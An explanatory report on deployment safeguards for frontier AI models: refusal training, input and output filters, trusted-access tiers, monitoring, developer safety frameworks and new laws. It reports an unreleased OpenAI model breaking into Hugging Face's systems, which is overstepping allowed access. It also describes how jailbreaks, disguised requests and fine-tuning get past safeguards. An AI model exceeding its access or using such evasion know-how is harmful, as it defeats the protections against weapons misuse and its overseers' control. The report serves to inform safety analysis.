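# Deployment safeguards for frontier AI models: what refusals, filters, access tiers and monitoring achieve, and how to tell whether they are enough

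## What are deployment safeguards, and which risks are they meant to reduce?

Deployment safeguards are measures that limit the harm people can do with an AI model once they have access to it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use them on their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The main aim is to stop people from using a model to make weapons that could kill on a large scale or to mount serious cyberattacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, classes these as misuse, where a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. It separates misuse from misalignment, where the system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent.

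Most of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the software that runs it. Most users never have a copy of the file. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an API (a programming interface run by the developer), and the developer's computers run the model and send back the answer. Because every request and answer passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can filter them, close an account, update a filter after someone finds a way around it, or withdraw the model.

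None of that works on an open-weight model, one whose weights (parameters) anyone can download, run and alter, because whoever holds a copy can leave the filters out. Training the model to refuse doesn't help much either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards in the same ways, so Anthropic also protects the weights from theft. When it introduced a stricter set of protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives the company a chance to notice.

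### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a hosted model for help growing a dangerous pathogen. Details differ between developers, but the request meets roughly the following obstacles.

The account comes first because it determines which version of the model the person can use. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted people and organisations (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Giving vetted users a less restricted version is called trusted access. The person in this example has not been vetted, so they get Fable.

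The next safeguard is an input filter, or classifier, a separate automated system that reads the request and blocks it if it looks dangerous enough. It may be a language model instructed to judge the text, a smaller model trained for the job, or a "probe", which uses very little computing power to look for telltale patterns in the main model's internal computations. Someone has to set the threshold for blocking. A stricter threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones (false positives). Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger hacking skills, and that its filters will continue to block some benign work.

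If a request gets past the filter, the model itself may decline to answer. Developers teach it to do so through refusal training, which changes how the model responds but leaves its underlying knowledge in place. They have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge, either by leaving it out of the training data or by making a finished model "unlearn" it. But vaccines and weapons draw on largely the same biology, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning has so far remained technically elusive.

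An output filter then checks the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway. It is meant to catch harmful answers to questions that seemed safe.

Some checks happen after the model has answered. In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic described using more powerful classifiers offline, where they can run slowly because no user is waiting. Human reviewers may look at what these systems flag, and the developer can then close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. Because the user already has the answer, this review can only prevent later ones. By February 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had de-emphasised offline monitoring for chemical and biological misuse because it had not found the results actionable enough. It relied instead on paying outsiders to report vulnerabilities and on searching for working attacks in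 circulation.

### What a second layer is worth

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It uses several protections so that the system stays safe if one fails. It is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs this approach because no safety technique is good enough alone. It gives the example of nuclear power, where operators rely on surveillance and emergency plans as well as on the plant running properly.

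*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the arithmetic behind the case for layering safeguards. If layers fail independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. For example, if two independent layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests, the first lets through 100 of every 1,000. The second lets through 10 of those 100, or 1% of the original 1,000.

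But this assumes that the second layer does as well on the 100 requests that beat the first layer as it does on requests in general. If the same 100 requests fool both, all 100 get through. The combined miss rate is then 10%, and the second layer has added nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between. With miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between the two layers' failures on the same requests, the share that gets past both is

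p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two layers with 10% miss rates, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the 1% found by multiplying the two rates. The second layer still helps whenever it blocks anything the first one missed, but it helps less than it would if the layers' misses were uncorrelated.

The layers' failures are likely to be somewhat correlated, because the layers all surround the same model and an attacker can look for a weakness they share. One such weakness may be disguised requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and a disguise that gets past the input filter will probably get past the model too. A check on who the user is might fail separately, since it doesn't depend on the wording of the request. Software engineers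 ran into the same problem long ago. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson, who tested whether separately written versions of a program would fail independently and found that they didn't.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how much safeguards' failures overlap by putting seven safeguards around two small open-weight models and attacking them with automated searches. Failures were correlated, but no pair of safeguards was measurably more correlated than two runs of the same attack on a model without safeguards, so the overlap may largely reflect that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. More important for operators, the combined safeguards let more attacks through than separate measurements of each layer predicted, in every comparison precise enough to judge. They also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, against a predicted 60%.

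A guard classifier cut the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that an attack gets answered) from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard cut it only to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. Against a second kind of attack, the same classifier let through 19% of harmful requests. The tests used weak models from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current hosted systems, but the results are a decent reason not to judge protection by the number of safeguards.

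### The two threats

How good the layers need to be depends on who is attacking and what they want. Developers describe a plausible attacker and the route to harm in a threat model. Most of the work addresses two threats, biological weapons and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic (2026), in a policy proposal published in June, includes both among four categories of catastrophic risk that it wants the law to cover. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) shows that misuse has already occurred in both areas. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. According to WDBO, an American broadcaster, the biological cases included attempts at research that could have led to weapons.

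The standard biological threat model starts with an amateur. Anthropic's February report describes an individual or small group with modest resources, perhaps with an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a weapon that already exists. The work takes months, and Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. This person wants a tutor who can help when a step goes wrong. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts this with the internet, which can't give that help and is full of contradictory information.

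A model's uplift is the extra help it gives a person beyond the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic measured one kind of uplift by giving people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' rubric, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Every participant still made critical errors.

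A sceptic can reasonably argue that a plan isn't enough to make a weapon, because the hard part is laboratory skill. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot on this in 2024 and found no uplift from Claude. But the participants who had only the internet also did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many suppose. The pilot can't settle the question, because it had only eight participants and used fairly basic protocols.

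A second biological threat model concerns attackers who already have expertise. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes lowering the barriers for non-experts from increasing the maximum harm experts could cause. Experts might use a model as a team of expert colleagues to help design a new and more harmful weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

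Safety documents often treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single category, CBRN. Anthropic ranks biology first, as much for what AI can contribute as for how deadly the weapons are. Knowledge can greatly speed up work on biological and chemical weapons, while access to materials is a bigger obstacle to making nuclear and radiological ones. Chemical weapons rank below biological ones because an attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, and might get caught along the way. A virus can spread far beyond its first target. Materials are also becoming less of an obstacle to working with viruses, as synthetic DNA gets cheaper and standard kits and equipment get easier to buy. Anthropic also thinks that defences against an attack with a virus are hard to build and that there may be no early warning.

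Cyberattacks differ in nearly all these respects. The attacker may be a beginner or a professional who wants to work faster. An attack requires finding a flaw in software and writing code that exploits it, with no material to grow or obtain, so it can be prepared much faster than a pathogen can be produced. The attacker is likely to want finished work more than instruction, because a model can do much of the job itself. Defenders ask for many of the same things. Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, because people need to find flaws to fix them, but its filters block other security work that Anthropic considers riskier. Defenders can also patch software, which is one reason to regard cyberattacks as less catastrophic than a pandemic. Anthropic's formal risk reports leave cyberattacks out of the core threat models, and the blogger thezvi (2026) calls this choice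 odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own cut-off for "most". An amateur with months of work ahead needs dozens of good answers, so a jailbreak that works only once is of little use. Neither is one that makes the model's advice vague or wrong, as many seem to in Anthropic's limited testing. Anthropic therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that keep the model's answers specific and correct. The protections it introduced in 2025 explicitly did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

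This depends on an assumption about how weapons projects fail. Thezvi doubts the assumption because a would-be attacker may be stuck on one problem, in which case one good answer could be enough. Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether a single session could give meaningful help, and that it would be less sure of its safeguards if one could. The assumption also looks weaker for cyberattacks, where the attacker might want only one working piece of code.

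### Thresholds, and the risk that remains

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Many developers base tiers of protection on these thresholds. To see whether a model has reached one, they test what it can do with its safeguards off. Developers can also act before they are sure that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic put its stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 before it had determined that the model needed them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

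A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable probability and severity of harm. It applies to the model as deployed, with its safeguards. A model can be well past a capability threshold and still be below the risk threshold if its safeguards are good enough. Risk thresholds tend to be vaguer than capability thresholds. Anthropic's recommended standard for the industry is a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", with no number given for "significantly".

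A model's inherent risk is the risk it would pose with no safeguards, and its residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. A developer has to compare the residual risk with the risk threshold, but a block rate alone is not enough to estimate it. A system that stops 99% of harmful test requests may remove less than 99% of the risk, because the attackers who get through will tend to be the skilled and persistent ones, and they may account for most of the expected harm. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests combining data on how hard the safeguards are to beat with expert estimates of how many attackers there are, what resources they have and how long they would keep trying.

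A developer can set all this out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds. In the first, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. In the second, the developer accepts that the model has that ability and relies on red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards in order to find and measure their weaknesses. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

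## How do developers decide how strong the safeguards must be?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework that ties stronger protections to capability thresholds. The frameworks differ in where the thresholds lie and in how firmly the developer has promised to act on them.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic came first, with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy rested on if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would have to bring in a stricter set of safeguards. Each set had a number, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). The main purpose of ASL-3, for example, was to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill in the details once it knew more about the models that would need them.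 The policy also contained a promise to stop. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. (GovAI is a research institute that studies AI policy.)

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, kept the existing protections but changed the promises about future ones. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as its original ones, access controls for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks. But Anthropic no longer lists the controls a more capable model would need, because it found such lists too rigid. The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to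 make about the remaining risk, and which attackers that argument should cover.

Anthropic also separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. When a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic plans to keep ASL-3. It recommends that the industry meet the "strong argument" standard about individuals and small teams described earlier, which Anthropic expects to meet but doesn't guarantee. When a model can replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, the recommended standard rises so that even a well-resourced team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal its weights. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to help governments prepare. It says it cannot commit to following the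 industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's promise to pause is now much narrower. It commits to delaying its work if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to a delay if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model could cross both weapons thresholds without triggering either. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

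Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3. One was that models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the trials finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the protections it had planned might be impossible for one company to build. It cited the think tank RAND's judgment that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

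These difficulties are real, and Anthropic could have hidden them by defining ASL-4 to be easy to achieve. But its firmest commitments on misuse now cover protections it already has, and the harder ones have become recommendations.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI starts from the harm it wants to prevent. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a model with Critical capability could open up a new route.

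In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. In cybersecurity, High includes models that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical includes models that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working code to exploit them.

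OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. It compares the results with "indicative thresholds", scores it chose in advance as signs that the model may have reached a given capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then reviews the results. It can decide that the model has reached that level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

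If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff list the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm and match each one to safeguards. They also choose how to measure how well each safeguard works and what level it must reach. OpenAI can argue that users won't be able to get dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

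OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards against misuse before the company releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

### Google's Tracked and Critical Capability Levels

The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, are Critical Capability Levels. Google sets them by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1, released in April, added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. For misuse, this tier covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the Critical levels also cover cyberattacks and, on an exploratory basis, large-scale manipulation.

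Under the framework, Google first identifies the risks, then assesses the model's inherent risk, mainly through "early warning evaluations". It sets the alert thresholds for these evaluations somewhat below the Critical level so that a model doesn't cross that level unnoticed between assessments. If the model hasn't reached a Tracked or Critical level, Google treats the risk as acceptable and can go ahead.

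If a model has reached one of Google's capability levels, Google builds and tests safeguards, then estimates the residual risk. Google can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies' models already make possible. At a Critical level, Google must also produce a safety case. An internal governance body then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. For misuse risks, Google requires this decision, called risk acceptance, only before releasing a model outside the company.

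The biological tiers of the three developers compare roughly as follows.

| Developer | Lower tier | Higher tier | Standard for safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic training make a known type of weapon | Can replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon | Keep protections at ASL-3 strength or better, and extend them to more uses at the higher tier |
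| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or makes one without human help | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google | Tracked: helps attackers with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm | Critical: helps the same attackers, with added expected harm on a severe scale | Bring residual risk to "an acceptable level" |

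The three companies' tiers are not equivalent. Google's higher tier is closest to the lower tiers of the other two, since all three of these tiers concern attackers without great resources. A "critical" level therefore means something different at Google than at OpenAI.

### Acting before the tests are conclusive

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so doubt counted in favour of more protection. Anthropic could not make that case for Opus 4.

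The two-day planning trial described earlier was part of the evidence. The control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, though every plan still had critical failures. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the uplift was 2.53 times, below a threshold of 2.8.

Anthropic was right not to rely on the comparison with 2.8 alone. The result was below 2.8, but too close to it to be reassuring. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same score for the Opus 4 group would have put the ratio at 2.8. The ratio is also a loose guide to danger, because a plan that scores two and a half times as high isn't necessarily two and a half times as likely to work. If one remaining error is enough to ruin a plan, a much better score may add little to the chance of success. But a model that helps someone fix the last few errors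 could greatly increase that chance while barely raising the score. And with a control score of 25%, even a perfect plan would score only four times as high.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a web browser and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated the system as High capability in biology and switched on the corresponding safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary.

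The case for acting early is that unneeded safeguards block some harmless requests and use up computing power, while missing safeguards could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. Anthropic acknowledges that precaution also has a drawback. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a company that says only that it can't rule out a danger has a weaker case.

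The approach faced its largest test so far in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls. Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together, these developments led OpenAI to stop one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

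By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of writing code to exploit known software flaws. Because some of the test's material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led work, it also broke out of a well-defended web browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, and released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra (*Safety overview*, 2026).

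The framework clearly changed what OpenAI did, since the company accepted real delays. It is less clear that OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewriting was already under way. But OpenAI judged Astra against the 2025 definition of Critical, and some development continued throughout August under the stricter controls.

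OpenAI could reply that the rule took effect only once it was sure Astra was Critical, and that by then it had specified what the safeguards must do. They must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out certain kinds of attack, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These requirements are a specification of a kind, but they don't define how much misuse could get through before OpenAI would consider the safeguards inadequate.

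### How much protection is enough?

None of the three frameworks sets a complete risk threshold, which would specify both the severity of a harm and its maximum acceptable probability. A capability threshold determines when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but only a risk threshold can determine how strong they must be. OpenAI defines severe harm but gives no probability, so "sufficiently minimize" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Google's "acceptable" and Anthropic's "significantly more likely" are just as open to interpretation.

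*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, calls the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one. But it objects that the framework's safeguards sections generally don't specify the level of assurance required, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This is a big improvement, and Astra also has filters and monitoring around it. But OpenAI's framework calls for a required level of performance for each safeguard, and its announcement doesn't give one for refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra passed.

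The developers have reasons for avoiding numbers. They can test what a model can do, but to estimate risk they must also guess how many people will attempt an attack and how competent those people will be. Google says that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its own assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough.

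A poorly designed test can also mislead developers about how well their safeguards work. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on models with their safeguards on, but abandoned this approach in 2025 as flawed. A model that refuses direct questions will score low on such a test, even if someone with a good jailbreak could get much more out of it.

These are good arguments against a single pass mark that never changes, but weaker arguments for stating no limit at all. A developer that judges a residual risk acceptable must have some idea of how large a risk it would reject, even if it can only express this as a wide range. Publishing the range would let outsiders check whether the developer's decisions are consistent. The trial with Opus 4 shows that a developer can do this for capability. The result was below Anthropic's figure, and everyone can see that the company chose to be more cautious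 than the figure implied.

The level of protection a developer considers sufficient can also fall without any change in its model, because developers may take competitors' models into account. If another company releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must first conclude that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. Google may consider other public models whenever it judges residual risk. At Anthropic, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve any decision that depends heavily on a comparison with competitors' models.

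### A threshold that moved

Developers set their own thresholds and can change them. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal the model. Anthropic explained that the biological threat it had in mind involved many people having access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft.

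A more important change came a year later, when version 3.3 of the policy redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" attackers create such weapons. Now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to making them. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, at any stage from designing the weapon to releasing it. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

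Anthropic (2026) says the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording is more precise. Almost any useful scientific tool gives an expert some help, and people could argue indefinitely over how much help is significant. If the lack of a few rare specialists stops most teams, it makes sense to ask whether a model can fill that role.

But the new wording also appears to set a higher bar. A model that lets a specialist finish a dangerous project in half the time, but can't do the specialist's job alone, provides significant help without substituting for the specialist. The same goes for a model that makes good suggestions to a team that already has an expert. Such models fall below the new bar but still pose a risk.

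The timing is also a reason for suspicion, because the wording changed as models were getting closer to the threshold. Anthropic tentatively judged that Mythos 5.1 could not yet replace the rare experts, but that judgement applies only to the new threshold. Determining whether the model would have crossed the old one requires evidence on whether it significantly helps experts.

Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to extend its protections to more kinds of use, but would not require it to stop. The rewording matters less for these obligations than for what the company tells the public about how dangerous its models have become.

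### What the law requires

Until recently these frameworks were voluntary. Lawmakers have now made parts of them compulsory, mostly by requiring companies to have a framework and follow it.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must write a framework that defines tiers of risk, normally in terms of what a model can do. They must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Code requires companies to state the acceptance criteria that their own frameworks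 leave vague, but it lets each company choose them.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework describing their capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This is far lower than OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. But SB 53 doesn't specify the probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable or how strong a safeguard has to be.

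The definitions can differ because companies may use separate documents for the law and for their own policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce a promise in a company's best-known safety policy.

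New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but will give them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, annually from 2028.

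## How does training a model to refuse work, and how far can it be relied on?

Developers train a model to refuse late in its training. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and at that stage it will continue a dangerous recipe about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, which includes teaching it to refuse some requests.

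### From examples to written policies

The basic method has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, people write or select good responses to many requests, including polite refusals of harmful ones. The developer adjusts the model's weights so that similar responses become more likely. In the second stage, human raters compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a separate reward model, which gives each response a score r. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

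1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction. The assistant then practises on many requests, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters consistently prefer a refusal when someone asks for a bomb recipe, the model learns to refuse such requests.

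Assistants trained on human ratings of harm tended to become evasive. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers replaced those ratings with a model's judgments based on a short list of written principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of the principles. Later it compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. The researchers wanted the model to explain its objections instead of dodging the question, and they wanted to be able to change the rules without collecting new human ratings.

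With this method the principles shape the training data, but the assistant still has to learn the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful, gives it requests together with the relevant parts of the safety policy, and records its reasoning and answers. Another model, also given the policy, filters out bad examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers from the requests alone. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model has to learn what the policy says. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the policy.

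Making a model stricter usually makes it refuse more harmless requests too. But OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained with this method, gave fewer harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests.

### Rewarding a safe answer

A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same calculations, which concerned igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One request read like a technical exercise, and o3 answered in full, with a list of components. The other asked more bluntly how to light the charge, and o3 refused in one sentence after reasoning that the user wanted help with an explosive or incendiary device.

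OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce "safe completions", meaning the most useful answer that stays within the safety policy. Given the technical version of the request, GPT-5 reasoned that detailed figures could help someone set off an explosive. It withheld them, explained why, and pointed the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional. It also offered to draft a checklist of what to ask suppliers. A real fireworks technician would have found o3's answer more useful, but could get the same figures from the manufacturer.

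The training begins with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, on scales from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s

A severe violation has a safety score of s = 0, so it earns no reward however useful it is. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but not much help. If it scores 0.1 for helpfulness and an equally safe general answer scores 0.6, the general answer earns six times the reward. Offering good alternatives raises the helpfulness score because the grader gives credit for serving the user's underlying goals as well as for doing what they asked.

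This formula doesn't impose a hard limit on harm, though. An answer with slightly too much detail might score 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.72, which is higher than the completely safe answer's 0.6. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how harshly the grader marks borderline detail.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

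Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 requests taken from ChatGPT use, the version trained with safe completions was safer than the other on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the other version. They found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

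The biology results are less clear. On 620 requests related to biological risk, safe completions made the model more helpful than ordinary refusal training did, but no safer. GPT-5 was much safer than o3 on the same requests, so some of that improvement probably came from differences other than safe completions. Graders also judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. None of this is strong evidence about determined attackers, since ordinary ChatGPT users aren't usually trying to defeat the safeguards.

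Researchers have also tried to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model as it writes, so that a refusal comes with an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### What the training leaves in place

All these methods change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, but they leave the knowledge behind it in the model. Even keeping material out of the training data may not keep the knowledge out permanently. Anthropic removed some data to limit what Claude Opus 4.6 could do in biology, but thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this with further training.

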